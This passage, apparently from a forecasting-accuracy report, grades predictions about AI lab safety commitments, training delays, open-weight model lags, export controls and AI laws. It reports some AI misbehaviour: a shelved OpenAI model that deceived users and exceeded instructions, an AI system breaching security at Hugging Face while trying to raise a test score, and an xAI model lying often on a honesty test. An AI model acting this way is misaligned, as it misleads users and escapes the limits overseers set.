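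Hermle and Leicht were right about the direction of the change and, if Kaplan's explanation is accurate, largely right about its cause. They deserve credit for the argument, but nobody can calculate a Brier score for their forecast because they gave no probability or date, and because critics could call almost any revision "discarding" a policy.

Anthropic's own policy had always included the more specific warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones, as an Anthropic employee points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

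These clauses help forecasters because the companies state the condition for weakening a promise. A forecaster could have checked in 2025 whether any rival had matched Anthropic's promise to pause and, if none had, raised her estimate of the chance that Anthropic would withdraw it. For OpenAI, she would have to predict both whether a rival will release such a model and whether OpenAI will loosen its rules in response. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of either.

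### How well labs kept their promises

Longterm Wiki reports that companies' average compliance with the White House commitments was 53% across 30 indicators, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Outsiders can score only what companies disclose, so a secretive company may look worse than it is. No one seems to have forecast these rates in advance, so they do not count as a success for any theory.

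The scores also fit a simple race model poorly. OpenAI, which is at the centre of the race, has the highest score, while Apple, which does not compete at the frontier, has the lowest. One explanation is that many of the commitments require little sacrifice and that the best-known labs receive the most scrutiny. If so, the overall score is weak evidence of whether a lab would keep a promise that required a large sacrifice.

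The frameworks promised at Seoul are a more direct test of that. In February 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft that was mostly placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. There it ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, arguing that the threshold did not apply to coding models.

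Gallagher describes similar disputes at two other companies in February 2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, which under its framework should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance, but it first pointed to the older model's evaluations and later said it had done additional ones.

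All three companies kept their rules in place and argued that the rules did not cover the case. That makes questions about compliance hard to settle, because the company that wrote the rule also decides what it means. Gallagher's cases also don't show how often labs comply, because they come from The Midas Project, a group that looks for violations and has little reason to list the promises that labs kept.

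The third safety level in Anthropic's safety policy, ASL-3, was for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of autonomy. In April 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* gave a 72% chance that this would happen by the end of the year. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections before the deadline. If that counts as a "Yes", the forecast has a Brier score of 0.078.

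This question depends on both model capabilities and lab behavior, and traders may have been predicting Claude's abilities more than whether Anthropic would keep its commitment. Still, Anthropic applied a burdensome rule to itself when its rivals were at most a couple of months away. But the protections did not require it to stop selling the model, so committing to them is a much easier promise to keep than committing to a pause.

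### Labs that slowed down in 2026

In a simple race, each lab does better by going fast whatever the others do, because speed lets it overtake rivals that slow down and keep up with those that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position this way. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly argues that a lab that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

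Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. That expectation is the closest thing to a forecast of what followed, and it was wrong about the direction.

Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model from general release in spring 2026. Because rivals are so close, a lab that holds back its best model risks losing customers to the next company to match it. The restraint was brief, and two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were on the market by 12 June.

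On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users asked for without checking with them. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

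Anthropic's training delay is harder to explain as a problem with one product. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He denied that any specific incident prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier teams to alignment and other projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). A six-week delay would use up most of a two-month lead and exceed a one-month lead.

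No dated, probabilistic forecast of any of these three decisions seems to exist. The closest thing to a forecast of the third is *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*, a short story from spring 2026 in which Amodei writes an essay explaining a pause. Its author did not present it as a prediction, so it does not count as a forecast.

Outsiders also have trouble checking how much a lab gave up. Amodei announced the delay after Anthropic had decided on it, and the public has little besides his word for when training would otherwise have begun. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, someone inside the company might expose it. A lab can also delay a model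 without telling anyone, and the public record then omits the delay.

### Reputation, liability, security and regulation

Defenders of incentive models can reply that labs have always had interests other than speed, such as their reputation with recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, but it can be tested by checking whether rivals copy practices that win recruits.

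Liability could matter most for models like GPT-6.1 Astra, because an agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions can harm paying customers, and courts and regulators can act under existing law. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* gives the example of a consultant who used a cloned voice of President Biden in calls to New Hampshire voters, which the Federal Communications Commission acted against under a 1991 law on recorded messages. The penalties in newer laws are weaker incentives. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and OpenAI was worth $730 billion when Gallagher wrote.

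SB 53 may give labs a reason to promise less, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own rules can lower that risk by making them vaguer. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed compliance document instead of submitting its scaling policy.

Even a lab that only wants to win has a reason to care about security. Anyone who steals a model's weights catches up at once, so such a lab might accept a short delay to protect them. A security failure can also force a lab to pause training. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had to do this after a breach at the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, in which an AI system had been trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test.

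Regulation can push labs towards restraint whether they oppose it or support it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its expert panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. Some who expected a later date argued that voluntary restraint takes the place of government action. That would give labs that dislike regulation a reason to slow down voluntarily. Anthropic's motive would have to be different, since Amodei used the same essay to ask for mandatory testing and legal limits on pace. Such rules would also slow Anthropic's competitors, which removes the main disadvantage of slowing down.

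Anthropic's finances are consistent with either explanation. It raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's announcement. Hermle and Leicht's argument implies that investors would punish a lab for putting safety ahead of returns. But a company that has just raised that much money depends less on its investors for a while, and investors may think six weeks is too short to matter.

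### Whether the broader model still forecasts anything

This long list of incentives strengthens the objection that an analyst can explain any decision after the event. Suppose she admits this and gives every decision a 50% chance, which always scores 0.25. Compare her with a strict race theorist, who gives a 90% chance that labs will weaken costly promises and a 10% chance that they will hold back any given model. The result depends on which decisions they forecast:

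| Decisions | Strict race theorist | 50% on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dropped promise and the three slowdowns in 2026 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's three GPT-6 launches in September and its one shelved model | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The race theorist does badly on the first set because three of its four decisions were included because they surprised people. He beats the analyst on the second set, which includes ordinary releases, even though he misses the shelved model. Labs release most of the models they finish, so his average over a full year of releases would probably be better still.

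A base rate would have helped more by the autumn. Between spring and the end of September 2026, labs slowed down at least four times. Anthropic withheld Mythos, OpenAI paused training after the breach, Anthropic made temporary changes to its pace that Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Four events in about six months imply 1.33 in the next two. If they occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one more by the end of November was:

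1 − e^(−1.33) ≈ 74%

This kind of forecast doesn't require a theory of what labs want. But nobody seems to have published one in September, so it shouldn't count as a successful prediction. It also treats a withheld release and an emergency stop as the same kind of event, and it would not have predicted which lab would slow down or for how long.

The text of a lab's policy was a poor guide to these decisions. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February, then delayed a training run in November although no rule required it. A forecaster could have missed the policy change by trusting the old promise, or missed the delay by inferring from the change that Anthropic would never slow down. Ad hoc decisions to slow down are also harder to forecast, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Fortune that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead.

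The broader incentive model could become useful if forecasters stated in advance when labs will choose caution over speed. The 2026 cases suggest that a lab will slow down by weeks rather than many months, and more readily when it has other new models on sale or when the flaw would hurt paying customers. Those conditions come from cases with known outcomes, so only future decisions can test them. The first test could come in January, the earliest start Amodei gave for Anthropic's training run. Forecasters who think commercial pressure dominates should expect the run to begin that month, while those who take his stated reasons at face value should allow a larger chance of a further delay. Either forecast will be hard to grade unless Anthropic announces when training begins.

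## How accurate forecasts of open-weight releases have been

Anyone can check whether an AI company has published a model's weights, which makes forecasts of open-weight releases easier to grade than forecasts of training delays or safety promises. These forecasts also test both kinds of forecasting, because the company decides whether to publish, but how much that decision matters depends on how good the model is. Publishing weights adds little to what people already have if the model is two years behind the frontier, but gives nearly the best AI to anyone with enough chips if it is two months behind.

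Open-weight models usually aren't fully open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. People can run and modify these models but can't rebuild them from scratch.

### Why companies publish or withhold weights

Publishing a model's weights costs a company most when it also sells access to the model, because competitors can then sell the same model without paying to train it. Some companies use licences to limit the loss. The investor Tunguz, in *The Great Segmentation*, describes models with special terms for large cloud hosts as "open until you scale". A company can also sell access before it publishes, as the Chinese lab Moonshot AI did for 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

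Misuse is a second reason to withhold weights. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can remove an open model's guardrails. The developer also cannot take the weights back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor and respond to misuse. Governments may also restrict open releases. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies warned policymakers about powerful open models, and notes that closed labs stand to benefit from such scrutiny. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

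A company that is behind has more to gain from publishing its model's weights, because a free model that is nearly as good limits what the leaders can charge. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that the Chinese open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Publishing also attracts developers. a16z, a venture capital firm with a stake in the subject, says in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that 80% of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones.

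Nvidia has a different motive. It sells chips to anyone who runs AI models, so it loses bargaining power if a few closed labs and cloud companies control all the good models. Tunguz puts Nvidia's commitment to its own open models, Nemotron, at $26 billion.

These incentives suggest that a company will release its models' weights when it is behind and sell access when it is close to the lead. That is easy to see in hindsight, but a forecaster would have needed to know it in 2024.

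### Two opposite forecasts from 2024

The best-known prediction that open models would fall behind came from Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that labs had until recently published their best techniques, so new companies and open projects could use the same methods. The key ideas were now becoming trade secrets, he argued, and open source would have "a much harder time competing". In a passage quoted in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI*, he conceded that open models were "pretty good" but expected "far more divergence" between them and the closed frontier within a couple of years.

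Four months later the State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted nearly the opposite. It said that within a year an open alternative would surpass OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason step by step, on a range of reasoning benchmarks. Fortune (2024) reported the prediction that October, confirming that it came before the outcome. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published R1 and reported higher scores than o1 on two mathematics tests and on SWE-bench Verified. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* calls this its best prediction by degree of difficulty.

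R1 looks less impressive on a broader measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, defines an open model's lag as the time between the first day a public closed model had an equal or higher score and the day the open model's weights came out. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. R1 came out on 20 January 2025 with a lag of 130 days, which goes back to 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released a preview version of o1. So the preview scored at least as high as R1 on this index. The prediction was about reasoning benchmarks, so it is fair to count it as correct, but a question about overall ability would probably have resolved as "No". Cloutier and colleagues go further and claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

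Both forecasts depended mainly on how quickly methods would spread. Aschenbrenner was right that leading labs had stopped publishing their methods, but he overestimated how much secrecy would hold others back. A competitor can work out similar methods or use distillation, which means training its model on a closed model's answers. The State of AI Report correctly expected others to catch up quickly.

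The prediction's success also depended on DeepSeek's decision to publish R1's weights. If DeepSeek had only sold access to R1, the prediction would have failed even though the model matched o1 on the same tests. But DeepSeek had published its earlier models, so the decision was easier to predict than R1's performance.

Raschka's figures show no clear trend in the lag. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Aschenbrenner's defenders can reasonably argue that a lag measured in months hides a growing difference in ability, though "far more divergence" suggests more than that. If time horizons double every seven months, a four-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as the best open model can. If they double every four months, it can handle tasks twice as long.

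### Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese labs

When it released Llama 3.1, Meta was the leading American advocate of open models. By April 2026 it had released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through Meta's own service. The change fits the rule about incentives, because Meta now had a product worth selling. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It also scored higher than Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released later that month with a score of 151.6, although the margins of error overlap.

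On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Epoch AI rates its capabilities at 140.8 points, well below the 150.0 it gives GPT-5, which OpenAI began selling two days later. A forecast that OpenAI would publish weights was therefore correct, but it would have been wrong to infer that OpenAI would open its best model. Nor was gpt-oss-120b the strongest open model at the time, because Alibaba had published one with 145.8 points in July.

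Alibaba also fits the rule, since it published that model but kept the larger Qwen3-Max closed. Moonshot is an exception. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Under the rule, a lab in that position would be expected to keep its model closed.

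Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, as promised. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the next day that they were on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and added that Huawei had announced support for the model on its own chips. Moonshot did make one concession to the risk of misuse, saying it had cut hacking data before the release (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

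A forecast that Moonshot would keep its existing policy would have been right about this release. The company had already published Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6 and K3, and this time it had also announced a date. Forecasting that a company would keep its policy would have been wrong for Muse Spark and gpt-oss-120b, but right for nearly all of OpenAI's other models, which stayed closed.

The 2025 State of AI Report predicted that a major AI lab would change its policy and return to publishing frontier models to win over the American administration. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts this as correct because Nvidia and the start-up Poolside published weights and another start-up, Reflection, committed to doing so. That grade is generous, because Reflection had only made a promise and neither of the other companies' releases shows that it was trying to please the administration.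 OpenAI's release would have been a better example, but it came two months before the prediction.

Amazon has since joined the companies that publish model weights, when it released Ergo's on 1 December 2026. Raschka ranks Ergo as the best American open model.

### How far behind open models are

Estimates of the lag differ by several months, partly because open models are further behind in some skills than in others. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months on its general index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), also from Epoch AI, raised this to four months for the period since January 2026. Mozilla used METR's time horizons, and the UK's AI Security Institute studied hacking skills. Epoch AI also measured hacking, as Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and its *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photos of furniture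 assembly.

| Skill or index | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (UK institute) | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Time horizon (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

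The lag also depends on when in the release cycle it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had been released in the 29 days between. If a new open leader appears every three months and always matches a closed score that is two months old, the lag grows from two months to five between releases and averages three and a half. Anyone writing a forecasting question about the lag therefore has to specify whether it is the lag at release, on a given day or on average.

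Closed labs also affect the figure when they hold models back. Raschka warns that these labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos in the spring of 2026, comparisons with public models made open developers look closer to the frontier than they were.

### Forecasts of the lag and of who would publish

Some forecasters predicted that the lag would shrink. In December 2023, Meryem Arik of Doubleword, a company that sells software for running AI models, predicted that an open model would match GPT-4 in 2024. Arik marked this prediction correct in *Reflection on 2024 Predictions* (2024).

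Her colleague Jamie Dborin made a bolder forecast on 22 June 2026, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). Open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since summer 2024, and he fitted a straight line to it that reached zero on 3 December. He did not fully believe the forecast, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months, and much of the overall improvement came from coding.

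Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of the lead on the first index in October, but Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November. On 3 December, the day Dborin's line reached zero, Raschka published his estimate of 93 days. By that estimate, the flat line was about two months too high and the falling line three months too low, though the comparison is rough because he used a different index.

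Mozilla's figures invite a similar extrapolation. It estimates that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling at the closed models' pace, so open models would catch up in:

0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

That would be in the second half of 2027. Dborin's experience is a reason to doubt it, since a gap can shrink for two years on one measure while hardly changing on most others.

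So far, forecasters have been better at predicting the size of the lag than at predicting who would publish. A forecast in October 2025 that the lag would stay at three months would have been only a month off by May 2026. A forecast in July 2024 that Meta would keep publishing its best models and OpenAI would keep all of its models closed would have been wrong about both companies within two years. But these are only a few cases, and Aschenbrenner, the State of AI Report and Dborin gave no probabilities.

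The lag stayed small despite Meta's change of policy because other companies kept releasing open weights. On 3 December Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag would have been about six months without the Chinese labs. The estimates for hacking suggest that once a public closed model can find flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital should expect attackers to have a downloadable model with similar abilities six or seven months later, and possibly sooner.

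## How accurate forecasts of export controls and AI laws have been

A law passes through public stages that usually take months or years, while an official can impose an export control in a letter that takes effect the same day. Crowds of forecasters have scored well on whether AI laws would pass by a given date, mostly by predicting that they would not. They have had more trouble with executive acts such as export controls, where they often expected roughly the right measure but misjudged its timing, and sometimes did not expect it at all.

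### The Foretell, INFER and RAND programme

Much of the evidence from scored forecasts comes from one American forecasting programme. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, started it as Foretell to improve predictions of near-term events involving technology and security. In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, which a University of Maryland laboratory ran with the company Cultivate Labs to support US government decisions. RAND took over in 2024 and renamed the programme the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed. Its archive lists 409 published questions, 298 of them scored, and about 201,000 forecasts from 3,433 people.

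*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) describes a group of 50 selected forecasters who consistently beat the crowd that year. The programme ranked people by relative Brier score, which compares them with others who answered the same questions. This score cannot show whether questions about governments were harder than questions about technology. That requires looking at the questions themselves, so the table lists five of them with the crowd's last forecast before each one closed.

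| Would this happen? | Final forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US puts the chipmaker SMIC on its export blacklist by 14 October 2020 | 18% | No | 0.032 |
| US places new controls on any of five other Chinese chipmakers in 2021 | 36% | No | 0.130 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5 in 2023 | 2.27% | No | 0.0005 |
| US enacts a federal law regulating AI before 2026 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| US adopts broad new AI export controls, May to December 2025 | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

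The crowd's average score on the four questions about the government was 0.041, but always answering 0% would have scored a perfect zero. None of the five events asked about happened, so the scores can't show whether the crowd could recognise a coming change.

The closing dates also distort the comparison. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject to* (2020) closed to forecasts on 1 April 2021, with nine months of the year left, which helps explain why it has the worst score in the table. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many AI scientific publications will be published by EU institutions* (2022) stayed open until 1 January 2023, when the year it covered was over. Forecasts made just before closing would therefore make the publications question look easier even if it were not.

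Those two technical questions are also not good tests of whether people can foresee what models will do, because GPT-5's release depended on a decision by OpenAI and a count of papers measures how much researchers publish. The archive is more useful for studying how well crowds forecast government actions than for comparing those forecasts with forecasts of technology.

### Laws in Washington and Sacramento

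The federal law question was the easiest of the five. The crowd gave it only about a 4% chance on 1 May 2025, according to a participant's page on the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The remaining eight months were very little time for a bill to pass both chambers of Congress and get the president's signature (or survive his veto).

Congress did pass a law about AI that spring, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It did not count towards RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, which required binding rules on AI systems or their development. The organisers had explained in advance that this bill dealt with published content. If it had counted, the forecast of 4% would have scored 0.92 instead of 0.0016, although forecasters would surely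 have answered a looser question differently.

The question also excluded executive orders, which turned out to matter in the dispute over state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order cannot override state law the way a statute can, but the president can issue one without Congress. Someone who inferred from the Senate vote that Washington would leave the states alone would have been right about Congress but missed the order.

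California's two best-known AI bills show that even slow legislation can depend on one person's final decision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm, on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, the narrower law on safety frameworks. Newsom signs more than four-fifths of the bills that reach him. A forecaster who therefore gave each bill an 85% chance would have had Brier scores of 0.72 on the first and 0.02 on the second. The average, 0.37, is worse than the 0.25 from giving each bill a 50% chance.

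The timing of the governor's decision was much easier to forecast. California gives its governor a fixed period to sign or veto a bill, so in early September 2024 anyone could have predicted a decision by the end of the month. Companies could prepare for both outcomes and knew how long they would need to do so.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also followed a predictable procedure with an uncertain date. After the Parliament and the member states had reached a political agreement, Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence Act be published* (2023) asked whether the final text would appear in the EU's official journal before 25 May 2024. The crowd's final forecast was 16%, for a Brier score of 0.026. The Act appeared on 12 July, seven weeks after the deadline.

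Another crowd's final forecast, on the Act's contents, was even more accurate. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) concerned the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The crowd on Metaculus reached 99%, and the answer was "Yes". Forecasters could read the agreed text by the end, so the 99% is weak evidence of how well anyone had anticipated the negotiations.

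Forecasters did poorly on an older Metaculus question, *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions*. The 26 forecasters gave a 25% chance, and the question resolved "Yes", for a Brier score of 0.56. However, the Parliament had only adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to consider a legal status for robots, and no EU law followed. People who doubted that Europe would make AI a legal person lost points, even though they were right about the part that most readers would care about.

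The delay to the EU's AI Act is a harder test, because a forecast of "no change" would have been wrong. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described the rules for high-risk AI systems as taking full effect in August 2026, as the law then required. But the Commission had already proposed loosening the law in 2025, and on 16 June 2026 the Parliament gave final approval to a postponement, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (Matheson, *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, 2026).

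A forecaster who thought about incentives had a good chance of predicting that the EU would delay some AI Act obligations. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the delay to sustained industry pressure and to worries that the EU would not publish its guidance in time. Without that guidance, companies did not yet know how to follow the rules, which gave regulators a reason to postpone them.

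Experts had pointed to that weakness two years earlier. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and others in mid-2024. The panel broadly agreed that whether the rules would last depended more on implementation and enforcement than on their scope or technical detail. It also tended to rate the policies it liked best, such as a larger role for citizens, as less likely to happen. This is a useful habit in forecasting, because people often overrate the chances of what they want. However, the respondents rated likelihood on a scale from 1 to 5, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second, so few members could have judged how hard companies would push for a delay.

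The EU also gave plenty of warning. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, almost three months before the August deadline, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The same deal added a ban on AI tools that make nude images of people without consent, after a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok. An analyst who saw the package only as deregulation would have missed this ban.

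### Right about the chips, wrong about the date

Forecasts of chip controls have more often been wrong about timing. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that Asian chip companies would be drawn into the US-China trade war. The report marked this prediction wrong in 2019, but by 2022 it had plainly come true.

The first big step after that grade came on 18 December 2020, when the Commerce Department put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on its Entity List along with more than 60 other organisations (RANE's *The U.S. Deploys Its Export Blacklist Against China's Top Chipmaker*, 2020). American companies need a licence to sell to anyone on the list. The department said it would by default refuse licences for items needed only to make the most advanced chips, at 10 nanometres or below. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China as a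 whole. The U.S. government then worked with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies also make such equipment, and later extended its controls to cloud computing (American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*).

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States add SMIC to the Entity List* (2020), a question asked by the RAND programme's predecessor, opened in mid-September, soon after a Defense Department representative said the administration was considering the listing. The question covered four weeks, and forecasters settled on an 18% chance that SMIC would be added in that time. The United States added it 65 days after the deadline.

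That forecast was better than it looks to someone who remembers only that the listing happened. An 18% chance in 28 days, continued at the same rate for the 93 days from the opening of the question to the actual listing, comes to:

1 − (1 − 0.18)^(93/28) ≈ 48%

A crowd that believed this would have thought a listing before Christmas about as likely as not. The 18% applied to only one month, so a policy team that read it as "probably not" would have misunderstood the forecast.

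In a follow-up question on five other chipmakers, forecasters gave a 64% chance that none would face new controls in 2021, and none did. But the United States later put one of the five, Yangtze Memory, on the Entity List in December 2022.

Someone who foresaw the control could still have misjudged its effect. The limit at 10 nanometres was meant to stop SMIC from making more advanced chips, but the company produced a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone. CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls this a legitimate breakthrough.

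Two questions from 2025 show how a crowd can end with a good score without learning much. On Manifold's *US bans TSMC from selling advanced AI chips to all Chinese companies*, traders at one point gave a 53% chance that the ban would happen in 2025. A later copy of the page shows 3%. On the RAND question about broad new export controls, the crowd's forecast fell from about 55% on 9 May to 10% with three weeks left.

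The passage of time explains nearly all of the second fall. If a control had a 55% chance of arriving in the 237 days after 9 May, spread evenly, and none had come by the last 21 days, the remaining chance was:

1 − (1 − 0.55)^(21/237) ≈ 7%

In May, the RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd's forecast was 55%, which was of little use to someone who had to decide then whether to order chips early. The crowd's near-perfect final score doesn't mean that it came to understand the Trump administration better over the summer.

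### Four changes of direction in 2025

The crowd was correct to answer "no" on new controls, but export policy did change in 2025. In its last week in office, the Biden administration announced the diffusion rule, which set licensing conditions for advanced chips around the world and for the weights of some closed models (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025)). Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration said it was withdrawing the rule.

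Some lawyers had expected the AI diffusion rule to last. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a note to clients from 30 January, said that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials, and advised companies to start preparing. This forecast, based on incentives, was reasonable because both administrations wanted to keep the best AI out of Chinese hands. Trump's officials agreed with much of the aim but disliked the method. Manifold's question *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls* resolved as "No" in August.

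Assuming no change did not produce a clear forecast either, because it supported two opposite predictions. A forecaster could have assumed that an existing rule would remain, or equally that Trump would keep undoing Biden's AI policies, as he had begun to do on his first day by revoking Biden's main executive order on AI.

Policy on Nvidia's chips changed three more times that year. In April the administration began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In July it told Nvidia it would grant them. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, which one speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing described as six times better than the best chip then available to China. The April decision came too early for the RAND question, and the other three changes, including the one to the diffusion rule, loosened controls. A crowd could therefore score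 0.0025 on a question about tightening even though the government changed its policy four times that year.

An incentive model might have predicted the direction better. Nvidia wanted to sell, and the president wanted the world to run on American technology. But security officials and many members of Congress wanted the opposite, and each side's influence seems to have shifted within months. As in the bargaining model's chip example, much depends on the president's position, which changed in 2025.

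Deliveries of American chips to China also depend on Beijing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that China can approve imports selectively, or make companies buy domestic chips as a condition of buying American ones. A forecast of deliveries therefore has to cover both governments. If Washington has a 90% chance of granting a licence and Beijing then has a 50% chance of letting the chips in, the chance of a delivery is 45%. An analyst who estimated Washington's decision correctly but ignored Beijing's would put it at 90%, twice the correct figure.

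Beijing's incentives are hard to judge from outside. Chinese AI companies want the best chips they can get, but the government wants them to support Huawei and other domestic suppliers. A forecaster cannot infer from these two facts how many licences Beijing will approve.

### What two think tanks expected of 2026

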